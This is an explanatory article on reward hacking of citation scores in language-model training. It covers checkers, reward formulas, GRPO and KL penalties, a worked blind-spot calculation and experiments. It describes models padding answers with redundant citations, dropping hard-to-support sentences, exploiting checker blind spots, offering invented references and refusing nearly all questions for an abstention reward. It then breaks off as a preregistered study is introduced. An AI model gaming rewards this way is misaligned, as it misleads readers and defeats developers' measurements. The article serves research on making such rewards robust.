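# How language models game citation scores when they are trained on them

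## How a citation score is computed and used as a reward

A citation score is a number that an automatic program gives a language model's answer based on how well the cited sources support the answer's statements. Researchers first used these scores to compare systems, and now also use them as a reward in training. The model writes several answers, the program scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is a proxy for whether readers can check and rely on an answer, which is harder to measure. A rising score can mean that the model has learned to cite better evidence, or that it has picked up habits that raise the score without helping the reader, such as attaching extra citations or leaving out statements that are hard to support.

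### Cited answers and the programs that check them

In a cited answer, markers link individual sentences to source passages. Usually, a search program fetches passages that look relevant to the question, and the language model writes its answer with those passages in its input. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) presented the ALCE benchmark, which works this way. Its passages are 100 words long, short enough for a person to verify, and a sentence may cite up to three of them. Newer "deep research" systems run several rounds of search before they answer, but a scoring program still works on statements and the texts they cite.

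Attribution is the relation between a statement and a cited source that supports it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues turned it into a procedure for human annotators called "Attributable to Identified Sources". ALCE automates the same idea by passing a sentence if the cited passages alone support it. A false sentence therefore passes if the passage contains the same mistake. Passing also doesn't show that the model took the statement from the passage, since a model can write a sentence from memory and then pick a passage that agrees with it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that support checks are nearly useless for detecting this. Across four checking models and six language models, low support predicted that a statement came from memory with an average AUROC of 0.532, where guessing gets 0.5.

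A checker is a program that decides whether cited text supports a claim. A claim is one checkable statement, either a whole sentence or a smaller unit split from one. The support rate is the share of claims that the checker labels as supported. The two main kinds of checker are entailment models and LLM judges.

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For citations, the passage is the premise and the answer's sentence is the hypothesis. ALCE uses an 11-billion-parameter model from *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic consistency checks in which large entailment models did well across many tasks. The model was trained on six collections of labelled text pairs and outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and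 0 otherwise. When a sentence cites several passages, ALCE joins them into one premise.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade an answer or a citation. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge for TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. The prompt suggests checking whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of the statement. The model must reply with full support, partial support or no support, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.

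ALCE's entailment model decides only whether or not the cited text supports a statement. An LLM judge is more flexible because a developer can rewrite its instructions, for example to grade partial support or decide whether a sentence needs a citation. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists weaknesses of these judges: a preference for their own output, sensitivity to length and inconsistency across their own judgments. The two kinds of checker can also overlap, as in a system described in *Cite Before You Speak* (2025) that prompts an LLM with a few examples to do the entailment task.

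### Recall, precision and a worked example

ALCE computes two numbers from the checker's verdicts. The first, citation recall, is the share of an answer's sentences that are supported by their cited passages. A sentence counts as supported if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it.

Citation precision is the share of citations in an answer that help to support their sentence. A citation is precise if its sentence has recall 1 and either the cited passage entails the sentence on its own or the sentence's other cited passages together fail to entail it.

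Take the question "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" and suppose that the search returns three passages.

- **Passage A:** When the days shorten in autumn, trees stop making chlorophyll, the pigment that makes leaves green. The green fades as the remaining chlorophyll breaks down.
- **Passage B:** Leaves contain yellow and orange pigments, the carotenoids, all summer. Chlorophyll hides them until it breaks down in autumn.
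- **Passage C:** Farmers tap sugar maples in early spring and boil the sap down to syrup.

The model answers in three sentences.

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In autumn trees stop making the green pigment chlorophyll, and the green fades. | A | 1 | A |
| 2. Yellow and orange pigments that were in the leaf all summer then become visible. | B, C | 1 | B only |
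| 3. The reds come from anthocyanins, pigments that many trees make afresh in autumn. | none | 0 | – |

Two of the three sentences have recall 1, so citation recall is 2/3. Two of the three citations are precise, so citation precision is also 2/3. The citation of passage C fails both conditions because a text about syrup does not entail sentence 2, and passage B entails it on its own. Sentence 3 is true, but it has no citations, so it lowers recall and does not affect precision.

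Gao and colleagues did not require the smallest possible set of citations, because human writers often cite redundant sources to add credibility, and readers may welcome that for something like medical advice. They acknowledge a flaw in the precision rule. It counts a passage as irrelevant if the passage supports half of a sentence and the other citations already support the whole sentence, although a human reader would see some use in the passage.

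Other formulas give the same answer a different score. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open deep research model partly on a citation reward from an LLM judge. For each claim the judge grades how far the cited text supports it (1, 0.5 or 0) and whether that text is relevant to it (1 or 0). The two marks combine into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A claim without citations gets full marks for relevance, and its support mark is 0 if the judge thinks it needs a citation and 1 if not. The whole reward is

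0.6 × (average F1 over claims) + 0.4 × (share of citations that point to a snippet that exists).

If each sentence about leaves counts as one claim and the judge marks sentence 3 as needing a citation, the F1 scores are 1, 1 and 0. All three citations point to real passages, so the reward is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. The syrup passage probably doesn't lower the reward here, because the judge receives passages B and C as one block of text, and that block is relevant to the sentence.

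*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) keeps ALCE's tests but replaces the fractions with points. Each supported sentence adds 0.2 and each unsupported one subtracts 0.2, as do precise and imprecise citations respectively. Further points depend on whether the answer contains the expected information. The answer about leaves gets four gains and two losses for its citations, a total of 0.4. A fraction can never exceed 1, however many supported sentences the model writes, whereas with points each further supported sentence with one precise citation adds 0.4.

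Some rewards need no checker because the right answer is already known. *ATTRICITE* (2026) has a model find the source of a passage in a scientific paper, and the reward is one if the model recovers the paper that the passage's author cited and zero otherwise. *GenProve* (2026) compares the model's sentence-level citations with those in a reference answer. Most questions that people ask a model have no such reference, so a checker has to score the citations.

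### From a score to a changed model

A score changes a model only through a training method. The language model being trained is called the policy, and one complete answer from it, including any searches it runs, is called a rollout.

The simplest method is rejection sampling. The policy writes several answers to each training question, the scoring program ranks them, and the developers fine-tune the policy on the best one, as they would on a good human-written answer. Huang and colleagues did this sentence by sentence, keeping eight partial answers, sampling two continuations of each, and carrying the best eight forward. Shao and colleagues used a cruder filter, which kept only rollouts that scored above 0.6 on both citation precision and a rubric, a list of criteria that an LLM judge marks one by one. Rejection sampling makes the policy more likely to produce answers like the ones selected,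 but it gives the policy no information about what was wrong with the rejected ones.

Reinforcement learning also uses the bad answers. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in rollouts that did better than expected, and lower it for rollouts that did worse. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a second network, the critic, provides the expectation by learning to predict the reward. PPO also limits how far a single update can shift the policy. Huang and colleagues assigned the points for recall to the end of the sentence and the points for precision to the closing bracket of the citation. The penalty for passage C then applies to the marker for C rather than to the whole answer. In their experiments, this mostly worked better than a single reward at the end.

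*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic. GRPO draws a group of rollouts for the same question and gives each one an "advantage", the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage means a score above the group mean (*OR Else*, 2026). For example, if four rollouts on autumn leaves have citation recall of 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1, the average is 2/3, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If all four had the same score, all the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

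In GRPO, every token of a rollout normally gets the same advantage (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Training therefore makes the whole top-scoring answer more likely, whatever the reason for its score. If that answer reached a recall of 1 because it left out the sentence on red pigments, training reinforces the omission. Groups of eight rollouts are common; both Shao and colleagues and the *ATTRICITE* project used that number. *OR Else* cites earlier work which found that standard GRPO can favour longer answers because of the algorithm itself. So if answers grow longer during training, that alone doesn't show that the citation reward is the cause.

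Both PPO and GRPO usually include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its behaviour before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.) Huang and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward of each token. It equals a coefficient, β, times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model. A token that has become five times as likely gets a penalty of about 1.6β. GRPO usually has the penalty in the training objective itself, next to the advantages, as in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Shao and colleagues set β to 0.001 and found this small penalty useful for keeping training stable.

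The penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It therefore penalizes a policy for learning to quote better evidence just as it does for learning to drop difficult sentences. It also adds very little penalty when training strengthens a bad habit that the starting model already had.

### Reward hacking and its three sources

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with language models. Early in training, a high score goes along with real quality. Stronger optimization then pushes the language model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training data,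 where a high score no longer reliably indicates quality.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. No citation score ranks answers exactly as careful readers would, so we should expect some way of gaming it to exist. The theorem does not show whether training will find it.

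*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, which counts a policy as reward hacking only if the policy does worse on the true reward than a base policy, such as the model before training. Under this definition, a model that adds useless citations has not hacked its reward if it also supports its claims so much better that readers benefit overall. The same trained model can therefore count as reward hacking under one definition but not the other, and an experiment that measures only the final score cannot establish whether it meets either definition.

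Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits, from surface features such as length to the tools and logs around the model. For a citation score, it is more useful to sort it by whether the checker, the formula or the list of goals needs repair.

The checker sometimes labels a claim as supported when a careful reader would not. Suppose the model's citation for sentence 3 points to a passage that mentions red leaves but not anthocyanins. If the checker accepts the citation, recall rises from 2/3 to 1, but the reader gets a misleading link. Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. In the TREC comparison, GPT-4o answered "no support" for 1,211 of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, while human judges did so for 2,338. Some of that gap is human error, since an independent person who re-read 537 pairs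 agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges.

Choosing the answers that a checker scores highest also favours answers that it mistakenly scores too high. Gao and colleagues saw this without any training when they had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, automatic recall rose from 75.3 to 83.9, while recall according to human raters rose from 74.7 to 79.3. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, the gains were closer, at 10.2 points for automatic recall and 8.9 for human-rated recall. The sample was only 100 examples, but it is plausible that the selected answers were better for readers and that the checker's score overstated the improvement.

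**The formula rewards the wrong thing.** Here the fault is in the arithmetic that turns the checker's verdicts into a reward, so even a perfect checker would not help. One example is the free syrup citation under Shao and colleagues' formula. Another is the score of 0.4 that the same formula gives to an answer whose citations all point to real snippets but support nothing. Both examples follow from the formula and don't show that their trained model behaved in either way.

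**The reward omits a goal.** The checker and formula may both measure support accurately, but readers want more than support. If the model deletes sentence 3, citation recall rises from 2/3 to 1, but the reader no longer learns where the red comes from. In this case the reward leaves out coverage, which is how much of the information needed for a good answer is included.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show when this kind of omission does harm. A house has three rooms that are equally worth cleaning. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks a robot that cleans only the attic above one that cleans both other rooms, which is wrong. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true order. In their example, a designer can safely leave things out if their combined value is no more than that of the least valuable thing the reward counts. Coverage is not a minor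 omission, but a reward that includes it needs a way to measure it, and that measure is another proxy.

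## What training on citation rewards does to a model

Huang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, with one reward for what an answer contains and two for its citations. They then repeated the training with some rewards removed, so their results show what happens to coverage when only citations are rewarded.

### An early experiment with separate rewards

Before training, LLaMA-2-7B reached a citation recall of only 14.4% on ELI5, even with two example answers in its prompt. Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned it to imitate cited answers from ChatGPT, which raised its recall to 49.7%, and then trained the fine-tuned model with rewards. Their roughly 3,000 training questions came in equal parts from ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, such as the directors of films that Kirk Douglas produced.

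Besides the points for each sentence and each citation, the model gains 0.2 for each item of expected information in its answer and loses 0.2 for each missing item. In PPO, these points go to the end of the answer. For ASQA and QAMPARI, the expected information is a list of short phrases, which the program matches exactly against the answer. On QAMPARI, the penalty for missing items stops once the answer has five correct ones. For ELI5, an OpenAI model derived three statements from each reference answer, and an entailment model checks whether the new answer contains them. An answer with two of the three gets 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 for its content.

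Rejection sampling followed by PPO gave the best results overall. In the table below, answer recall is the share of the expected information that appears in the answer.

| | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| ELI5 citation recall | 49.7 | 60.9 |
| ELI5 citation precision | 45.7 | 60.2 |
| ELI5 answer recall | 12.0 | 11.5 |
| ASQA citation recall | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| ASQA citation precision | 68.0 | 76.3 |
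| ASQA answer recall | 35.6 | 40.1 |
| QAMPARI citation recall | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| QAMPARI citation precision | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| QAMPARI answer recall | 17.3 | 16.7 |

On ELI5, citation scores rose by 11 to 15 points, but coverage fell by half a point even though it was part of the reward. On ASQA, every score improved. The trained model also beat ChatGPT on citation recall on all three datasets, with 60.9% against 50.9% on ELI5.

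These figures may overstate the improvement for readers, because the entailment model that picked the training answers for rejection sampling also graded the test answers. For PPO, Huang and colleagues used a smaller entailment model to save time. PPO on its own raised ELI5 citation recall by only 1.6 points and precision by 5.4, whereas rejection sampling on its own raised both by about 9. Rejection sampling may be the better method, or some of its advantage could come from learning what that particular entailment model accepts, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

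A test on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the model had not trained on, gives some evidence of a real gain. The share of supported sentences rose from 51.3% to 66.1% after training, while the answers became shorter, falling from 7,293 sentences in total to 6,256. The number of supported sentences therefore rose from roughly 3,740 to 4,140, so the model did more than delete sentences that were hard to support. The share of its claims that were factual, measured separately, hardly changed, rising from 83.5% to 83.8%.

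Huang and colleagues also read 30 answers from the final model and sorted the citation errors. They report only percentages, which fit a total of 19 errors. In 12, the model misread its sources, for example by listing "Kiske" as a band when the passage says it is the title of an album by the singer Michael Kiske. In six, it cited irrelevant passages, and in one, it made a correct statement but gave the wrong passage number. This is weak evidence because the sample is tiny and there is no matching count from before reward training, when the model may already have been making all of these errors.

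### Removing one reward at a time

In their ablation, Huang and colleagues removed parts of the reward. For this, they trained a separate model on each dataset and used only rejection sampling.

| Rewards used | ASQA answer recall | ASQA citation recall | QAMPARI answer recall | QAMPARI citation recall | ELI5 answer recall | ELI5 citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 | 61.3 |
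| Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 11.2 | 62.9 |
| Correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 23.1 | 16.0 | 13.6 | 41.1 |

Without the correctness reward, answer recall fell by more than a quarter on QAMPARI but barely changed on ASQA. The QAMPARI answers were almost as long as before (10.9 tokens on average instead of 11.2), but a smaller share of the listed items was correct, so recall fell mainly because the model named wrong items. Dropping the reward also didn't improve citation recall on QAMPARI, which was slightly lower than with all three rewards.

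Training on correctness alone did more damage to the citations, with citation recall on ASQA falling from 77.7% to 49.5%. Answers grew longer on all three datasets, which Huang and colleagues explain as an attempt to include more of the expected information. A citation reward was clearly necessary in this experiment, but how much harm it did without a correctness reward depended on the type of question.

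### Why a checker's average accuracy is not enough

All the citation figures above rely on the verdicts of an entailment model, and such models are right most of the time. Average accuracy doesn't tell us what happens when training favours accepted claims again and again, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that a model's claims fall into three groups:

| Kind of claim | Share at the start | Chance of passing the checker |
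|---|---|---|
| Supported by the cited source | 80% | 0.90 |
| Unsupported, ordinary | 19% | 0.05 |
| Unsupported, in a blind spot of the checker | 1% | 0.99 |

A blind spot is a kind of unsupported claim that the checker almost always accepts. The checker's overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.19 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 90%.

In each round, the model writes claims for new questions. The developers keep the accepted claims and retrain the model until its new claims have the same mix as the accepted ones. After the first round, 0.72 / 0.739, or 97.4%, of the model's claims are supported.

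| Round | Truly supported | In the blind spot | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 1.0% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 1.5% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 90.3% |
| 20 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 90.7% |
| 30 | 82.1% | 17.9% | 91.6% |
| 46 | 50% | 50% | 94.5% |

The early rounds improve true support because they remove nearly all the ordinary unsupported claims. After round 2, true support falls in every round while the pass rate keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the pass rate would miss the decline. The checker itself doesn't change, but its accuracy falls from 90% on the claims the model wrote at the start to 45% on those it writes by round 46.

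The outcome depends on the pass rates of supported and blind-spot claims. Each round multiplies the ratio of blind-spot claims to supported claims by

(pass rate of blind-spot claims) / (pass rate of supported claims) = 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

If this number is above 1, blind-spot claims eventually take over, however rare they are at the start. The two groups are equal in size after ln(80/1) / ln(1.1), or about 46 rounds. Making the blind spot ten times rarer delays this only to about round 70. But if blind-spot claims passed 85% of the time, they would become rarer each round, even though the checker would still be wrong about most of them.

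The checker's mistakes on supported claims matter too. If it accepted only 70% of supported claims, the two groups would be equal after about 13 rounds. A stricter checker can therefore make the problem worse if it rejects more supported claims without fixing the blind spot.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which compares LLM judges for citations, cites earlier work in which weaker supervisors still produced strong improvement as long as their rewards pointed in the right direction. The paper takes this as a sign that an imperfect judge need not spoil training. The calculation supports this, provided that no kind of bad claim passes more often than good ones.

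The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The checker stays the same throughout.
- The model can write a blind-spot claim for any question.
- Nothing else in the reward counts against such claims.
- Supported claims keep failing 10% of the time, so the model never learns which wordings the checker prefers.

The last assumption matters most, because the blind spot would give no advantage if the model learned to phrase supported claims so that they always passed. One round here also changes the model far more than a typical reinforcement learning update does, so 46 is not a forecast for real training.

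A KL penalty can stop the takeover. Suppose that each answer is a single claim and earns a reward of 1 if it passes. Under the policy that best balances reward and penalty, the final share of each kind of claim is its starting share multiplied by e^(pass rate/β), where β is the penalty's weight, and rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. The blind-spot share ends at about 1.6% with β = 0.3 and at about half with β = 0.02. Huang and colleagues used 0.3 and Shao and colleagues used 0.001, but their rewards have different scales, so these values don't show which model was safer.

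### Learned rewards that failed in training

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) produced this kind of failure in real training runs with small, single-task models, before citation rewards were common. In one experiment, a model had to complete a partly filled Sudoku grid, and its reward came from a classifier trained on a million valid and invalid grids. The researchers deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids as valid. These were the only grids in the data that ended in 7.

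The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all 1,000 grids in a separate set of invalid grids that ended in 7. During reinforcement learning, the share of the model's grids that ended in 7 rose to around 85%. The average reward climbed above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. When a model had only learned to imitate the grids labelled as valid, including the planted errors, 74.7% of its grids were valid.

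A classifier can have a blind spot even when its training data contains no labelling errors. In another Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. Its accuracy on test data was still 96.5%, because the test grids also ended in 1. After reinforcement learning, fewer than 10% of the model's grids were valid.

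Pang and colleagues found similar failures with real text. Expert annotators had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in a set of translations as error-free. A translation model trained with a reward based on those labels and a KL penalty (coefficient 0.1) began to put ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations. Its score for similarity to human translations never rose above 21.0, while a model trained without the reward scored 23.1.

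In the case closest to a citation reward, a summarizer's reward came from a classifier that judged, with 79% accuracy, whether articles supported a summary. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After the summarizer was trained on this reward, more than 90% of its summaries had two tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues point out that the articles may technically support such near-empty summaries. Classifier errors are therefore only part of the problem, because the reward didn't require a summary to contain any information.

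These experiments show that the failure can happen, and Pang and colleagues don't claim that it always will. In the Sudoku experiments, they planted the flaws in the data themselves and chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest reward on validation data, a choice that probably made gaming more likely. They suggest staying closer to the original model, training a second classifier to spot outputs that don't look like human references, and collecting new human labels on the model's latest outputs. They consider new labels effective but expensive. In one of their translation experiments, even a large KL penalty did not prevent repetitive text.

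### Recent systems that reward support

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use an entailment model or an LLM judge in the reward. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses an entailment model and rewards citations only in statements that contain a correct answer. It also rewards declining to answer when the sources are insufficient. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research models, uses an LLM judge and the same weights as Shao and colleagues. The judge's instructions let it label a statement "fully supported" when the source covers most of the information in it. A mostly supported sentence with one invented detail could therefore get full marks, although nothing in the paper shows that the model learned to write such sentences.

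*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible case of gaming. Its system, VERITAS, trains a model that alternates between searching Wikipedia and reasoning about the results. A checker judges whether the model's reasoning is grounded in the text it has just retrieved. This is closely related to checking citations, though the model does not write any. The checker is a 14-billion-parameter model trained to copy the verdicts of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples.

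VERITAS gives 1 point for a correct final answer and only 0.05 for grounded reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that raising the grounding reward above 0.05 made the answers worse. They also got better answers when they rewarded only correctness for the first pass through the training data and then phased in the grounding reward.

| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning judged as grounded |
|---|---|---|
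| Correctness reward only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Grounding reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Grounding reward phased in later | 44.7% | 69.7% |

Zhou and colleagues say that the model trained with the grounding reward from the start learned to hack it, but the table gives only limited support for this. That model missed an improvement of 1.4 points but answered no worse than the one trained on correctness alone. If correct answers are the true goal, this would not count as reward hacking under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The same checker that supplied the reward also produced the grounding figures, so the jump to 76.6% could come from better reasoning, from exploiting the checker's errors, or from both. The number of correct answers doesn't depend on that checker, so the small rise from 43.1% to 44.7% is the more reliable result.

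In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the gain with a second checker. They trained models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and to answer US bar exam questions, with a reward that gave support from the evidence twice the weight of correctness. To measure support, an entailment model compares the model's reasoning with each part of the evidence and computes the probability that the part entails the reasoning minus the probability that it contradicts it. The reward uses the result furthest from zero, so reasoning that one part of a record strongly supports can earn a high reward even if another part contradicts it almost as strongly.

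For Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the trained models, the diagnosis score rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. Support also improved on the bar exam, but the test had only 173 questions, so the changes in accuracy were well within the margin of error.

Tamo and colleagues also trained the model without the support reward. Its diagnosis score was then about 3 points higher, at 57.5, but its average support score was 56.4 instead of 77.0. Training on correctness alone had still raised the support score from 45.3, whereas in the experiment by Huang and colleagues it sharply reduced citation recall. This is probably because the hospital record contains the evidence for the right diagnosis, so a model that reads it more carefully improves on both measures. Tamo and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of answers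 in which the preferred answer was chosen only for how well the evidence supported it. The support score reached 62.4 and the diagnosis score hardly changed, at 38.7, but some of the preferred answers came from other models, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of selecting for support.

To see whether the models had merely adapted to the checker used in training, Tamo and colleagues graded five of them again with a different entailment model. Every measure still improved, but by less:

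| Change after training, in percentage points | Training checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that were correct and supported | +5.3 to +29.8 | +1.0 to +16.0 |
| Diagnoses that were wrong and contradicted by the evidence | −1.5 to −13.4 | −0.3 to −1.8 |

Tamo and colleagues attribute the smaller changes to the second checker's lack of medical training. That is plausible, but the pattern would be the same if the model had partly gamed the checker used in training. The second check makes it unlikely that the whole improvement was an artefact of the reward, but its true size remains uncertain.

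## Adding citations that do no work

An answer with three links to the same fact can score higher than one with a single good link, even though a reader who follows all three wastes some effort. Grading the answers again with a second checker can expose gains that depend on the first checker's errors, but it doesn't help when both checkers judge every citation correctly and the formula rewards unnecessary citations.

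### How an extra citation raises the reward

Citation recall treats all the passages that a sentence cites as one text. If one passage supports the sentence, that passage joined to another usually does too, though the added passage might contradict the sentence or cause the checker to make a mistake. So a model that can't identify which passage holds the evidence can improve its chance of a good score by citing them all. If recall were the only reward, the useless citations would carry no penalty.

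Citation precision penalizes some of these citations, such as the one to the syrup passage. But a passage that supports the sentence on its own always passes, no matter how many other passages also support it. Suppose the search also finds passages D and E, which both explain, in different wording, that trees stop making chlorophyll in autumn and that the green fades. The model can cite both for sentence 1 without changing the text of its answer.

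| Citations on sentence 1 | Citation recall | Citation precision | Points under Huang and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| A, D | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| A, D, E | 2/3 | 4/5 | 0.8 |

Precision rises even though the syrup citation is still there, because it is now a smaller share of the citations. Each further citation adds less to precision, and adds nothing once every citation is precise. But the points that Huang and colleagues use keep adding up. D and E together add 0.4, as much as a new supported sentence with its own citation.

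This assumes that the precision test is the same as ALCE's. Huang and colleagues describe it as a test of whether a passage is "necessary" to entail the sentence, and reading that word strictly reverses the result. With A and D both attached to sentence 1, neither is necessary, so each would lose 0.2 and the answer's total would fall from 0.4 to −0.2. They probably used the lenient version, because they took their reward functions from ALCE. Their model also saw only five passages per question, which leaves little room for duplicates, far less than an agent has after opening forty web pages.

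The scoring also rewards guessing. Sentence 3, about the red pigments, loses 0.2 because it has no citation. Attaching a passage earns 0.4 if the checker accepts it and loses 0.4 if the checker rejects it. On average, guessing scores better than leaving the sentence uncited whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Many readers, however, would rather have no link than one that is usually wrong.

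Under Shao and colleagues' reward, a model can reduce the penalty for an invented citation by adding real ones. The reward gives up to 0.40 for citing snippets that exist. An answer with three real citations and one invented one gets 0.30, and adding six more real citations raises that to 0.36, even though the invented one is still there.

All of this follows from the formulas, but a model may or may not learn to do it. The rise in citation precision that Huang and colleagues measured doesn't show whether it does, because duplicate citations that each support the statement on their own raise precision too. The most direct evidence would be a count of citations per sentence at successive points in training. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) both counted sources per answer instead. The counts rose in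 both studies, but an answer can gain citations just by making more statements.

### A limit and a penalty

Zhang, Lv and colleagues train search agents on questions that combine many conditions, using a reward called CaRR. A judge reads all the pages that the final answer cites and decides which conditions they support. Since the judge pools the pages, an agent could cite every page it had seen without losing any reward. CaRR therefore counts at most 20 cited web addresses. A footnote says this is to stop agents from hacking the reward by citing large numbers of pages. The limit looks like a precaution, since the footnote doesn't mention an agent that did so.

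Their agents stayed far below it. On a selection of hard search questions, the larger of their two agents cited 3.8 pages per answer before reinforcement learning, 3.5 after training on correct answers alone, and 4.3 after training with CaRR. During CaRR training, the number of conditions that the cited pages supported and that connected to the answer rose from 4.5 to 5.2, out of about 10. This count grew roughly in proportion to the number of pages, which suggests that the agent was gathering more evidence and not just padding. The evidence is not conclusive, because the reward is based on this same count and a successful exploit would raise it too.

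A limit of 20 is high enough for honest answers to such questions, but a literature review might need 50 sources, and CaRR would ignore 30 of them. The limit also doesn't prevent padding below it, so an agent that needs four pages can add sixteen others without penalty.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, used a penalty instead. Their agent searches Wikipedia, then either gives a short answer with a justification and a list of cited documents, or declines to answer. An LLM judge has the correct answer and a list of the facts needed to reach it. The judge counts how many of those facts the citations cover, which gives the coverage score, and estimates how many citations are redundant or irrelevant.

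| Share of citations that are redundant or irrelevant | Penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Under 25% | 0.25 |
| 25% to 50% | 0.5 |
| Over 50% | 1 |

Zhang, Fan and colleagues added the penalty to prevent "citation hacking", in which an agent cites every document it has retrieved to maximize coverage. Where they introduce it, they describe this behaviour but don't report having seen it. They document a different exploit in their training runs. When they gave a fixed reward of just 0.05 for declining to answer, a model that hadn't first been fine-tuned on example searches came to decline 99.9% of questions.

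The penalty is weaker than the table suggests. The training compares 16 rollouts per question, and it normalizes each part of the reward separately within that group, where GRPO normally does this to the total. The advantage of a rollout is then

2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy.

Suppose all sixteen rollouts reach the correct answer, so the outcome term is zero. Eight cite everything and cover all the necessary facts, while the other eight choose their citations carefully and miss one fact. After normalization, coverage and redundancy are both +1 for the padded rollouts and −1 for the careful ones. The padded rollouts get an advantage of 3 − 1 = 2, and the careful ones get −2. Training therefore still favors citing everything in this example, however small the difference in coverage. The penalty reliably discourages padding only when careful selection covers just as much.

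Normalization can also hide how much padding a rollout contains. If only one of the sixteen rollouts has any useless citations, its normalized penalty is almost 4, whether a fifth of its citations are useless or nearly all of them.

The penalty can also apply to honest use of several sources. Under the judge's instructions, a citation is redundant if it repeats a fact that another citation provides. An agent that backs a medical claim with two independent studies would have one redundant citation out of two, and a penalty of 0.5. Gao and colleagues deliberately allowed such citations in ALCE. The stricter rule suits Wikipedia questions with a single chain of facts, but on a disputed question, agreement between independent sources is part of the evidence. The main results cover accuracy and refusals but not citation counts, so they don't show whether the penalty changed how the agent cites.

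### Citations rewarded for their appearance

The checkers in these systems read the cited text, but a human or automatic grader who never opens the sources can judge only by appearance, so an invented reference earns as much credit as a real one. Naboulsi investigated whether ordinary post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, has taught models to exploit this.

Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine, and the models answered them without a search tool. A third of the questions have a well-known source, and another third have only an obscure one. The rest have no correct source, so any citation a model offers as one is fabricated.

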